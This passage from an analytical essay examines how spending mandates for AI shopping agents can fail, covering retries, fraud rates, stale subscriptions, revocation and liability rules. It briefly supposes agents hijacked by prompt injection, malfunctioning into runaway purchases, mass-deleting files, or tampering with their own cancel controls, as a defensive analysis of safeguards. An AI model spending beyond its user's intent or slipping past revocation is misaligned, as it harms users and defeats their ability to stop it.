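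Many lenders also split one payment into several smaller debits. Suppose a borrower owes $300 and has $80 in the account. A single request for $300 fails, and the bank charges the borrower $34. Three requests of $100 each would also fail, and would cost the borrower $102 if the bank charges for every failure. The lender loses little by trying, and if the account had held $250, splitting the payment would have brought in $200.

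Banks closed 36% of the accounts in which a lender's debit had failed. The debits may not have caused all of these closures, since people who borrow this way are often short of money already. The figures are also old and come from an unusually troubled part of the lending industry. But they show what an incomplete mandate permits. The borrowers owed the money and had agreed to the debits, and a cap of $300 would have allowed all three requests. The mandates lacked a limit on the number of attempts. The CFPB was then considering a limit that would have stopped lenders after two failures in a row.

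An AI agent could cause similar damage without any motive, just by retrying a failed payment. AP2's rule against reusing a mandate helps prevent duplicate purchases, but it would not by itself limit retries after a failure.

### Charges with no valid mandate

A thief can also set up payments from someone's account without the owner's consent. Official figures suggest that this is rare in Europe. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, payment companies in the European Economic Area reported 73,935 fraudulent direct debits in 2024. That is about four in every million direct debits, compared with about 150 in every million card payments.

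| Measure | Where and when | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent direct debits | European Economic Area, 2024 | 0.0004% | 0.001% |
| Fraudulent card payments | European Economic Area, 2024 | 0.015% | 0.033% |
| Fraudulent variable recurring payments | UK, January to June 2025 | 0.004% | 0.015% |
| Fraudulent single open-banking payments | UK, January to June 2025 | 0.014% | 0.021% |
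| Debits that customers disputed as unauthorised | US, average published in January 2026 | 0.05% | Not published |

The European direct-debit fraud rate is low but not stable. The value of the fraud tripled in a year, from €36 million to €112 million, while the number of cases fell by 38%. The average fraudulent debit in 2024 was €1,516, three times the size of an ordinary one. Most of the value came from payments the account holder had not authorised. But in the second half of 2023, in two-thirds of cases a fraudster had manipulated someone into consenting.

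*Financial Crime within Open Banking Journeys* (Delesalle, Davey and Joachim, 2025) gives figures for banks that handle over 60% of the UK's open-banking payments, which an app requests from the customer's bank. Variable recurring payments, which have caps enforced by the bank, had less than a third of the fraud rate of single payments by number, but the gap by value was much smaller. The figures don't show that the caps made the difference, because customers may use the two kinds of payment for different purposes. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, has no separate category for direct debits in its main fraud statistics.

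The American rate measures something else, though it looks much worse. Nacha, which governs the US network for bank-to-bank payments, puts the average rate of debits returned as unauthorised at 0.05% (Bennett, 2026, *Should RDFIs Have a Role in Identifying First-Party Fraud?*). The network carried 35.2 billion payments in 2025, of which 15.6 billion were credits (Nacha, 2026). The other 19.6 billion were debits, so the rate implies nearly 10 million such returns a year.

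These are customers' claims, and forgery has not been proven. According to Compliance Alliance, some customers falsely deny agreeing to payments, and some banks return the money with little or no checking. Bennett advises banks to find out whether the company has debited the customer before, which suggests that some disputes concern a biller the customer knows. Europe's fraud figures, by contrast, may leave out customers who recovered an unwanted debit, because the EBA and ECB explain that payment companies should not automatically report a refund within eight weeks as fraud.

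### Forged consent and stale consent

Stale consent appears to cost much more than forgery. The UK government estimates that consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on 9.7 million subscriptions they don't want, according to CMS's *Cancel culture*. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) recorded a total of £1.28 billion in payment fraud for 2025, including scams in which the victim sent the money. Unauthorised payments alone, the closer comparison with forged mandates, cost £722 million in 2024, according to Credit Connect's *Over £1.17bn lost to fraud in 2024* (2025), and direct debits are not among the main categories in that total.

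The comparison is rough because banks report individual cases of fraud, whereas the figure for unwanted subscriptions is an estimate. BCLP's *UK government targets subscription traps* notes that free or discounted trials that turn into paid subscriptions are a main source of the spending, so the estimate also mixes consent that became outdated with consent that was doubtful from the start.

The UK estimate is also far below what the American study might suggest. It puts unwanted payments at about 6% of the £26 billion that consumers spend on subscriptions. The share would be about half if inertia doubled sellers' revenue entirely through payments people didn't want. Part of the difference is that the American estimate includes months in which subscribers were happy to have the service, and it covers only ten large services. People also can't report a subscription they have forgotten.

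Even the lower figure is evidence against the fourth premise as a general rule. About 94% of subscriptions match what people want at a given moment, which is a good record for any one mandate. But the mismatches persist because nothing in the mandate ends them, and they cost more than the forgeries that signatures and identity checks can prevent.

### From a seller's mandate to an agent's

These findings come from mandates that authorize a seller. An AI agent with a mandate acts as the payer's own delegate, so both the incentives and the possible damage are different.

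| | Recurring payment | Agent mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the authority | A seller or lender | An agent acting for the payer |
| What the holder gains if consent goes stale | Further payments | Usually nothing, unless the agent's provider earns from purchases |
| What the mandate covers | A known service or debt | Any action that fits the terms |
| Usual pace | Monthly | As often as the terms allow |
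| Cost of a month's inattention | Usually one known charge | Anything up to the total limit, if there is one |

The lessons from Amazon and the payday lenders apply less strongly to AI agents because the incentives differ. A subscription seller earns more when customers forget they are subscribed, so it has little reason to remind them. An agent does not itself profit from forgotten subscriptions, and a user could even tell it to look for unused ones. But the agent's provider may have the same incentive as the seller, depending on how it makes money. If it takes a commission on each purchase, it also profits from a mandate that the user has forgotten.

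Agent mandates can also expire much sooner. The mandate for the Friday flight, for example, ends on Wednesday night. The user's plans might change within those few days, but there is no time for the long decline in interest that Einav and colleagues observed. Their results apply mainly to standing mandates, such as one for weekly groceries or a flight home every weekend.

Outdated consent is more dangerous under those standing mandates when an agent has discretion over what to buy. An unwanted subscription keeps buying the same thing at a known price, while an agent with an outdated purpose keeps making new choices, such as booking hotels in a city where the user no longer works. Each booking may still meet the mandate's terms, in which case the software that checks it won't flag an error.

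More frequent purchases also increase the damage. A subscriber who makes an active decision every five or six months pays five or six monthly charges in between. Over the same period, an agent that buys something every day will make about 170 purchases, and one that books a weekly flight will buy about 24 tickets. At up to $600 each, the tickets could cost over $14,000. Most people would notice a $600 fare sooner than a small subscription, so the estimates of inattention fit small, frequent purchases best. A total budget would limit the loss in either case.

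Agents may also create more forgotten subscriptions. An agent that shops on ordinary websites will see the same enrolment pages as a person, and could accept a membership while buying something else. OpenAI's Operator avoided most manipulative designs when it worked alone, so a capable agent may fall for fewer of them than a hurried customer. But when an agent enrols its user, the user hasn't seen the page. The seller then holds a separate mandate, which continues after the agent's authority has expired.

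The low rate of direct-debit fraud is the least useful evidence about agent mandates. It means that few thieves manage to take money this way without the account holder's consent, but someone who hijacks an agent through prompt injection doesn't need to forge a mandate, because the agent already holds a valid one.

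## Withdrawing a mandate in time

The fifth premise of the substitution claim is that the user can stop the agent in time. Besides a legal right to withdraw the mandate, the user needs a practical way to exercise it, and whoever releases the money has to act on the withdrawal before the next purchase.

### The right to stop the next payment

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A consumer can stop a preauthorised transfer by telling the bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days before the scheduled date, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the bank must honour an oral order that meets this deadline. The bank may ask for written confirmation within 14 days, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Stop-Payment Procedures*. If the consumer doesn't send it, the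 oral order lapses.

In the UK, an account holder can cancel a direct debit through the bank. Companies can also take regular payments from a card under a continuous payment authority, which gyms, insurers and payday lenders often use. The cardholder can cancel this authority through the bank or card issuer without first getting the company's agreement, according to MoneySavingExpert (2012), a consumer advice site.

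Direct debits within SEPA, the European system for euro payments, come with similar rights. European Union rules also let account holders tell their bank to limit the size or frequency of a company's debits, or to block the company altogether. A customer who expects a €40 phone bill can set a ceiling that the phone company can't raise.

| Payment | Whom the payer can tell | Deadline for stopping the next payment |
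|---|---|---|
| Preauthorised transfer (US) | The bank | Three business days before the scheduled date |
| Direct debit (UK) | The bank | End of the business day before |
| Continuous payment authority (UK) | The card issuer or the company | End of the business day before |
| SEPA direct debit | The bank | End of the business day before |

These deadlines depend on the payment having a known date. To stop an American debit due on Friday, the customer has to contact the bank by Tuesday. But the mandate for the Friday flight lets the agent pay at any time between Monday and Wednesday night, so a notice period of three business days would last as long as the mandate. The right in Regulation E also applies only to transfers that recur at substantially regular intervals, so it wouldn't cover a single flight and probably wouldn't cover purchases an agent makes whenever it finds a bargain.

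Stopping a payment doesn't end the contract that requires it. A gym member who cancels the direct debit may still owe membership fees for the rest of the year.

### When the bank doesn't stop the payment

Customers who tried to use these rights often got the wrong answer. Consumer Focus, then a British consumer watchdog, had mystery shoppers ask nine major banks how to cancel a continuous payment authority. MoneySavingExpert reported that 44% of advisers gave a wrong answer or none. Banks told about 28% of customers that they could only take the matter up with the company collecting the money, contrary to the regulator's rules.

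A year later the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that many banks and building societies had failed to cancel these payments when customers asked, according to MoneySavingExpert (2013). The regulator ordered them to comply, and customers who had lost money could claim it back.

Australian banks have had similar trouble with direct debits, although their code of practice requires them to process a cancellation promptly and bars them from suggesting that the customer go to the company first (Law Handbook SA). The Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Banks Continue to Provide Incorrect Information about Direct Debit Cancellation* describes mystery-shopping tests in which staff gave compliant answers 20% of the time in 2008, 34% in 2011 and 46% in a later, small-scale test. The Australian Banking Association's *BCCC* (2021) gives a rate of 44% for November 2018 and 71% for March 2021.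 In *Banking Code Committee concerned by direct debits compliance* (2021), the independent chair of the Banking Code Compliance Committee, which monitors the code, still called the improved result a significant cause for concern.

The tests measured what staff said they would do, not whether the debits stopped. Some customers who got a wrong answer would have called again and succeeded, while some who got the right answer may still have lost money. However, New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman did receive a dozen complaints in six months about banks that had not cancelled direct debits, according to Consumer NZ's *Banks not cancelling direct debits*. One customer had ended a gym membership, but the gym kept collecting payments and the customer couldn't reach anyone there. The bank said it couldn't help, and refunded the overpayment only after the ombudsman became involved.

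Users may be able to revoke an AI agent's mandate by pressing a button, which would make badly trained call-centre staff less of a problem. But users could also be sent back and forth between more companies. A gym debit involves a gym and a bank, whereas an agent's purchase can involve the agent's provider, a wallet, a card network and a merchant, each of which could tell the user that stopping the agent is somebody else's job.

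Cancelling the card is not a reliable alternative. Visa and Mastercard run updater services that pass a replacement card's number and expiry date from the bank to merchants that keep card details on file. This helps people who want their subscriptions to continue, but it also continues unwanted ones. The services don't reach every merchant, which helps explain why so many subscriptions in the study by Einav and colleagues ended when a card changed. If an agent's wallet updates the card automatically, the agent could likewise keep spending after a user replaces the card to cut it off.

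### Making sellers accept a cancellation

Governments have also tried to make it easier to cancel with the seller. In 2024, the US FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required businesses to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, days before it was due to take effect. The FTC had found that the rule would cost more than $100 million a year but had not published the preliminary analysis that the law requires for such rules, according to the National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC’s “Click-to-Cancel” Rule Days Before Enforcement* (2025).

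As a result, businesses don't have to follow the rule (Crowell & Moring's *Clicking All the Right Boxes*). On 11 March 2026 the FTC asked for comments by 13 April on whether to change its older rule on subscriptions (Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026)). The agency would still have to propose a specific text before it could adopt one.

The FTC still brings individual cases under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, according to BCLP's *I’m Not Dead Yet* (2026). New York City adopted its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026, according to Bode's *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On* (2026). How Americans can cancel a subscription therefore depends partly on where they live.

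The UK is closer to a national regime. According to a government statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), its main features are clear information before sign-up and a reminder before a trial ends or a contract renews for 12 months or more. Consumers who signed up online must be able to cancel online. They also get 14 days to cancel after a trial converts or a contract renews for 12 months or more.

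TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* reports that the subscription regime's start date slipped twice before the prime minister brought it forward from spring 2027 to January. *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026*, which supply much of the detail, are still in draft and need approval from both Houses of Parliament. They set a start date of 1 January 2027 and apply only to contracts made after the regime begins. Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027* adds that the draft guidance excludes utilities, financial services and telecoms.

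The regime will thus do little at first for the roughly 155 million subscriptions already active in the UK, a figure from *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’* (Mann, 2026). It also leaves automatic renewal in place. Reminders help subscribers who read them, but payments continue unless they cancel.

Both countries' rules govern the contract between a customer and a seller, so they could help a user leave a membership that an agent had accepted. But they weren't written for agents' mandates, and they don't require the agent's provider to offer a way to withdraw the agent's authority to buy.

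### What a late withdrawal costs

Suppose an agent malfunctions and makes a $50 purchase every minute, and the user notices after eight hours. By then it has made 480 purchases and spent $24,000. With a cap of $150 a day, its authority would have run out after three purchases. By comparison, a forgotten subscription at $15 a month costs $180 in a year.

The loss before the agent stops depends on four things:

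loss = *a* × *f* × (*d* + *s*)

Here *a* is the amount of each purchase, *f* the number of purchases per minute, *d* the number of minutes before the user notices, and *s* the number of further minutes before the withdrawal takes effect. A better revocation system can reduce only *s*. In the example, the user loses $24,000 even if an instant stop button makes *s* zero. If the withdrawal takes an hour to work, the user loses another $3,000. If it takes three days, the user loses another $216,000, assuming the account holds that much.

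A three-day delay in cancelling the $15 subscription will cost at most one extra payment, so that notice period is tolerable for a monthly debit. It is useless against a fast agent, which can act many times in three days.

A notification for each purchase would reduce *d*. If the user saw the messages after ten minutes, the loss would be $500. But a notification sent at 2 a.m. probably won't wake anyone, while a cap works whether or not the user is paying attention.

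A total cap limits the loss to the amount of the cap, however long the user takes to notice a problem. A daily cap limits only how much can be lost each day, so the total loss also depends on when the mandate expires.

| Terms | Spent in eight hours on one day | Spent if nobody notices for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 a minute, no cap | $24,000 | Whatever the card or account allows |
| $50 a minute, $150 daily cap | $150 | $54,750 |
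| $50 a minute, $150 daily cap, expires after seven days | $150 | $1,050 |
| $50 a minute, $150 total cap | $150 | $150 |
| $15 monthly subscription | $15 | $180 |

Even the $150 in the daily-cap example depends on when the agent starts and when the cap resets. If the agent starts at 10 p.m. and the cap resets at midnight, the user will find two days' spending, or $300, at 6 a.m.

A total cap protects better than an instant stop button when the cap, *C*, is less than *a* × *f* × *d*, the amount the agent would spend before the user notices a problem. With $50 purchases every minute and a $150 cap, the cap is better if the user takes more than three minutes to notice. The stop button protects better when spending is slow. Suppose an agent places an $80 grocery order each week under an annual budget of $4,160. A user who notices after two weeks that the orders are wrong has lost $160, but can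 revoke the mandate to save the remaining $4,000, which the agent could have spent under the budget alone.

Expiry and total caps therefore protect the user better when an agent can do serious damage before the user notices, while revocation matters more when the user learns of a problem before the agent acts. If the trip falls through on Wednesday morning, neither a $600 cap nor a Wednesday night expiry stops the agent from buying a useless $540 ticket. Only a withdrawal that takes effect before the agent pays will help. The fifth premise can fail for this purchase even though its maximum cost is modest.

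The same reasoning applies to actions other than payments. An agent told to tidy a folder could delete thousands of files before anyone stopped it. Requiring the agent to ask for approval after 20 deletions would limit the damage, provided the software that controls the files enforces the requirement.

### Who has to know about the withdrawal

Telling an agent to stop may not be enough to protect a user in a dispute with a bank. *Goodwin's Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's guide to American rules, explains that someone who hands payment credentials to a person or an AI agent is generally responsible for the payments that follow, unless the bank knew of a revocation or breached its own security procedures. Notice of the revocation therefore has to reach the bank too. Goodwin advises providers to let users narrow or withdraw an agent's authority easily, and to apply the change before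 the next transaction.

Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has no procedure for telling merchants, wallets and card networks that a user has withdrawn a mandate. It relies mainly on short expiry periods and spending limits instead. It recommends, but doesn't require, that the shopping agent offer a way to manage active mandates, and it treats management through a separate wallet or other Trusted Surface as outside the specification.

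This leaves a gap if the agent itself has gone wrong. Pressing "cancel" in the agent's app may remove the mandate from a list, but a merchant that receives a copy will still find a valid signature and an expiry date that hasn't passed. The cancel button should therefore run in ordinary code that the AI model can't change. It would be safer to let the user cancel the mandate directly with the wallet, since the agent can't get a payment token without the wallet. Blocking the card at the wallet would also prevent new purchases under the mandate, but it would stop every other payment on that card too.

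Developers can add a revocation check. AP2 mandates can carry any standard field of the credential format AP2 is built on, including an optional status field that can point to a list of withdrawn credentials. This helps only if a merchant or wallet checks the list. If it downloads a new copy once an hour, an agent could use a withdrawn mandate for up to an hour.

BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* criticised version 0.1 of AP2 for lacking revocation while an agent is running. BIAN has an interest in this criticism because it offers its own protocol as the remedy. Version 0.2 still lacks a standard withdrawal procedure, although BIAN's account of how version 0.1 authorised agents doesn't apply to it.

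Some payments will already be in progress when the user revokes a mandate. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading order that passes its check and then waits in a queue. Before the order goes to the broker, the agent's trading limit falls. If the software still treats the queued order as approved, the trade goes through under authority the agent no longer has.

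Shajari's solution is to number each version of the agent's authority. The order receives its permission under version 41, and the reduction creates version 42. A final check, just before the order takes effect, compares the two numbers and rejects the order. The order would need new permission under version 42 to go ahead. The system rejected outdated orders in tests with a simulated broker, but Shajari evaluated it only for trading and doesn't claim to have proved that it offers protection elsewhere.

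For the flight, the equivalent would be to check for revocation when the airline charges the card, as well as when the wallet releases the token. If the wallet releases a token at 9:00, the user revokes the mandate at 9:01 and the airline charges the card at 9:02, a check at 9:00 alone lets the purchase through. A second check at 9:02 would stop it, but no check can stop a charge made before the user revokes. AP2 allows wallets and card networks to invalidate tokens they have already issued, but it mentions this as a defence against duplicate purchases and doesn't require it.

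### Agents that pass on their authority

A mandate is harder to withdraw when an agent gives part of its task to other agents. Suppose a user's travel agent asks a hotel agent to find a room, and the hotel agent asks a booking agent to pay for it. The user may know only about the travel agent. If the user revokes the travel agent's authority and the revocation notice goes no further, the booking agent can still pay. If each agent passes on the notice, the delays add up, and one agent that is offline or compromised can keep the notice from reaching the agents after it.

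Spending limits can multiply in the same way. If the travel agent has a $150 budget and gives ten sub-agents permission to spend $150 each, they can spend $1,500 between them unless every payment counts against the same total.

An old common-law maxim for human agents, *delegatus non potest delegare*, means that a delegate cannot delegate. Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The principal can give that authority expressly, or it can follow from custom or the nature of the work. For example, a client who hires a large removal company presumably expects it to send its own crew, while someone who chooses a particular portrait painter doesn't expect a substitute. An agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

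The Restatement also accounts for the delay before people learn of a withdrawal. A revocation ends an agent's actual authority when the agent has notice of it. Even then, a merchant who has dealt with the agent before and does not know about the revocation may be entitled to rely on the agent's apparent authority.

These rules don't bind AI agents, but they suggest a sensible default for mandates. An agent should be able to pass on its authority only if the terms allow it, and the terms should specify how far. AP2 doesn't yet provide this default. According to its documentation, one shopping agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another, but the current version doesn't cover this.

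Blycha and colleagues propose a legal register that ties every AI agent to an identified person or organisation. Their definition of an agent covers any agent created by another, including copies, so a sub-agent would still be linked to whoever is responsible. The design includes a "legal kill switch" to end an agent's authority. They have not yet tested the proposal empirically, and they list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. A merchant that accepted unregistered agents would have no register entry to check.

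Technical proposals link each sub-agent's authority to the grant above it, so that all of it traces back to one original credential. The booking agent would have to show its own permission, the hotel agent's and the travel agent's, all leading back to the user's mandate. Whoever releases the money would check the whole chain. If the user withdrew the mandate, every permission below it would fail, even if the user had never heard of the booking agent. Separate keys for each agent would still show which one had acted, and would let the user cut off the hotel agent without stopping the others.

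This works only if the party releasing the money checks the current status of the original mandate, which brings back the problem of outdated lists. Alternatively, sub-agents could be given credentials that expire after five minutes unless the user's wallet renews them, so the wallet can revoke them by not renewing them. Even the agent that spent $50 a minute could then make only about five more purchases, for $250, after the user told the wallet to stop. A lost message would also end the sub-agent's authority instead of extending it, much as an unanswered approval request prevents a purchase. However, a short network failure could interrupt work the user still wants done.

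## Who pays when an agent stays within its mandate and still gets it wrong

Caps and expiry dates limit how much money an agent can misspend, but they don't recover it. The sixth premise of the substitution claim is that someone can put right the errors an agent makes within its mandate.

### Three kinds of complaint

A payment is unauthorised if someone without authority made it, such as a thief with a stolen card number. It is authorised but not delivered if the user agreed to the purchase and the seller didn't supply what it promised. It is authorised but wrong if the purchase met every stated term and the seller delivered, but it isn't what the user wanted.

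Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is valid, and every seller supplies what the agent ordered.

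| Complaint | Version of the family's trip | Where the claim goes | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | A thief uses the card to book a fifth ticket | The bank or card issuer | The bank, card issuer or merchant |
| Authorised but not delivered | The hotel has no room when the family arrives | The hotel, then the card issuer | The hotel |
| Authorised but wrong | The flights are on the wrong weekend | The airline's refund policy, then the agent's provider | The family, unless one of them agrees to pay |

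The flights belong in the last row only if the signed terms left out the dates. If the terms included the dates, the agent broke the terms, and the family can point to the breach. But if the family mentioned the dates only in conversation and the agent left them out of its draft, the booking passes every check. Wagman counts everything the family meant as part of the mandate, and so describes the trip as within the agent's spending authority but outside its mandate, but a card issuer can compare the booking only with what somebody recorded.

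Real-time approval would have given the family a chance to refuse the flights. But if a parent had approved the wrong dates, the family would have had no better claim afterwards.

### What existing payment systems refund

The SEPA direct debit is the most generous of the older systems. A consumer can get any debit refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason, and has 13 months to dispute an unauthorised one. The eight-week refund is the only common payment right that plainly covers a purchase that was authorised but wrong. But the refund doesn't cancel the contract, just as stopping a payment doesn't, so an airline could still demand its fare.

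The UK's Direct Debit Guarantee has no time limit on claims, but it covers only payment errors, not correct debits for something the customer regrets. If the biller or the bank makes an error, such as taking the wrong amount or collecting on the wrong date, the customer's bank must give a full and immediate refund. The bank then recovers the money from the biller, which has to indemnify the banks as a condition of using the system.

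*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains how Regulation E, which covers debit cards, limits American customers' losses after a theft. Customers bear at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that their card is missing. The limit is $500 if they take longer but report it within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows the theft. After that, they can lose everything that a prompt report would have saved. In one of Benton's examples, a thief spends $100 on the day after the theft and $600 two days later, and the customer, who calls the day after that, bears $500 of the $700.

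Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits a customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. It also lets customers dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin thinks this gives an agent's user more room to back out of a credit card purchase than a debit card purchase.

| System | Unauthorised payment | Authorised but wrong |
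|---|---|---|
| SEPA direct debit | Refund within 13 months | Refund within eight weeks, no reason needed |
| UK Direct Debit Guarantee | Refund, no time limit | No refund unless the biller or bank made an error |
| US debit card or transfer | Customer bears up to $50 or $500 if they report in time | No right under Regulation E |
| US credit card | Customer bears up to $50 | Possible if the customer can argue non-acceptance or faulty delivery |

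The card networks voluntarily protect customers more than the law requires. Customers are not liable for unauthorised payments and have extra rights to a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for American retail banks, warns that an agent seeking lower costs may route payments through newer systems, such as stablecoins, that lack these protections. An agent could save a family $20 this way but lose them the right to dispute a $2,000 fare. A mandate therefore needs to specify the payment method as well as the price.

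There is little official data on how often refunds go to people who deserve them. In the United States, about one in 2,000 debits is returned as unauthorised. That rate counts claims, whether or not they were justified, but it is some evidence that an easy claims process doesn't lead to mass abuse. But most of those debits paid known bills, which people have less reason to regret than a hotel that software chose for them.

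### Whether easy refunds make a loose mandate safe

No mandate can cover every problem, but users have less need to foresee them all if they can get a refund for anything they don't like. A user could tell the agent to buy "a decent winter coat" and send the coat back if it is ugly.

The argument can be made more precise. Let *p* be the chance that a purchase is wrong, *A* its price, *r* the chance of getting the money back, and *h* the effort of making a claim. The average loss per purchase under a mandate is:

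*L* = *p* × [(1 − *r*) × *A* + *h*]

If the user instead approves each purchase, spending time worth *c* and catching a share *q* of the mistakes, the average cost is *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*. The mandate is better when *q* × *L* is less than *c*.

Suppose purchases average $80, 3% of them are wrong, each approval takes 50 cents' worth of time, and the user catches half the mistakes. The table compares the results without refunds and with them, assuming users recover the price 90% of the time and spend $5 worth of effort per claim.

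| | Average cost with a loose mandate | Average cost with approval |
|---|---|---|
| No refunds | $2.40 | $1.70 |
| Refunds in 90% of cases | $0.39 | About $0.70 |

With these numbers, refunds make the mandate better than real-time approval if users recover the price at least 65% of the time, even though they approve purchases as carefully as before. For a $600 flight, they would need to recover it at least 95% of the time, which few airlines' refund policies would allow. Easy refunds can therefore justify a loose mandate more readily for coats than for flights.

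A refund also depends on the user noticing the problem in time. Einav and colleagues estimated that subscribers think about a subscription in about 18% of months on average. At that rate, about two-thirds of them would not think about it for two months, by which time an eight-week refund period would have expired. A family that books a hotel in January may not discover how far it is from the beach until they arrive in July.

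Refunds also shift some of the loss to other people instead of removing it. A shop can resell an unworn coat, but an airline can't resell a seat after the plane has left. The seller in Wagman's example did nothing wrong, but a successful chargeback would make it pay for the agent's mistake. According to Goodwin, merchants with too many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing their ability to take cards. Large merchants may be able to pass the cost to the agent's provider by contract, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

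Some claims will be false. Goodwin expects "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute", since someone who dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to describe it as a failure of delivery. Agents may make such claims more common because they remove the shopper's chance to reconsider before buying. A dispute rate of 3% on agents' purchases would be 60 times the average rate at which American debits are returned as unauthorised.

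Sellers and banks can respond by refusing agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, a law firm's guide to purchases by agents, predicts that merchants without reliable proof of authorisation will use their fraud controls to block agents. JPMorgan Chase already blocks agents from shopping with credit card details that its customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a group of global banks fear these tools are developing faster than consumer protections. Generous refunds would make mandates safer for users, but could lead more sellers and banks to refuse agents.

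Money can't repair every mistake. A refund for the flights doesn't give the family back the weekend they had arranged to take off work. If an agent sends a confidential document to the wrong client or deletes the only copy of a file, there may be no payment to refund.

### The user, the bank and the agent's provider

American law gives a user less protection from their own agent than from a thief. The eCFR doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or other means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If a customer lends a debit card to a relative to buy groceries and the relative spends $700 on a television, the customer bears the full $700. If a thief had spent the $700 and the customer had reported it promptly, the customer would have lost at most $50. Benton notes that a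 bank can't hold the customer liable for more than that even if the customer wrote the PIN on the stolen card.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law treats an AI agent as it treats the relative. Goodwin considers the dispute between a user and a bank largely settled in the bank's favour. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the question open, asking whether a customer who authorises an AI agent has "provided" an access device, and what would happen if someone compromised the agent. The association also calls it unclear, at best, whether an agent has the "actual, implied, or apparent authority" that would take a credit card purchase outside the $50 limit on the cardholder's liability.

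One reason for doubt is that the regulation refers to a "person" who received the means of access. Software isn't a person, and as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out, American law can't hold it responsible. A court might instead treat the company that runs the agent as the person. Wallets that hide the card details from the agent make the question harder, because the user may never have given those details to the agent or its provider.

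Businesses have even less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers commercial payment orders, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally liable for the payment even if nobody authorised it.

No statute decides whether the user or the agent's provider bears the loss, so courts would apply general principles case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Goodwin gives the example of a connecting flight that meets the user's stated terms but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that every flight request includes an unstated condition that the traveller can make the connection. The provider could answer that the user set the terms and the ticket met them.

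Even a user with a good claim over a $5,000 trip may not find it worth pursuing, because a lawyer could cost more than the trip. Participants at a symposium held by the Consumer Bankers Association doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against agents' providers, because legal fees are high and most online services use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions. They also expected consumers to have too little bargaining power to negotiate better contract terms.

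Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The airline could rely on this to hold the family to its counteroffer, a fare without checked bags, although nobody in the family saw it.

### The UK and the European Union

British and European rules leave the same gap. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, finds no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's limits. It suggests that regulators might borrow from the UK's rule on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Under that rule, the victim's bank must refund most losses, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the bank that received the payment.

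The analogy fits a hijacked agent better than one that makes a mistake. Banks can look for signs of fraud in a payment, so making them pay gives them a reason to check more carefully. But neither bank could have known that the family's flights were on the wrong weekend, and there is no criminal's account to freeze. Applying the rule to a £4,000 trip would cost each bank £2,000 and would not improve the agent's next booking.

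It is also unclear whether an agent can properly authenticate a payment. British and European rules generally require a customer making an electronic payment to give two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and a fingerprint, and an agent can't supply a fingerprint. Freshfields suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, which shows that the user completed the check earlier. Current rules don't explicitly provide for this, so payment companies may have to ask regulators whether it is enough.

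### Whom a signed mandate helps

Under both American regulations, the bank or card issuer has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment. A signed mandate makes this much easier. It also helps the merchant, because a card issuer can usually pass the cost of a disputed payment to a merchant that lacks good evidence of authorisation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes AP2's signed mandates as a way to produce that evidence and to trace where an error occurred.

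A signed mandate can support either the user or the seller in a dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an instruction to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for next Saturday's 8 p.m. show, for up to $400 each. If the agent buys tickets for Sunday, the mandate is the user's best evidence, because anyone can check the show date against the receipt. If the agent buys seats behind a pillar for $390 each, the seller's best evidence is that the user signed a mandate allowing any seat for up to $400, with no mention of the view.

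A mandate therefore helps the user when the agent broke a recorded term. If the agent did something the terms didn't mention, the mandate helps the other parties, because without it they would bear the burden of proof and the user would get the benefit of the doubt. Wagman similarly argues that a signature can't prove the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly or acted in their interest.

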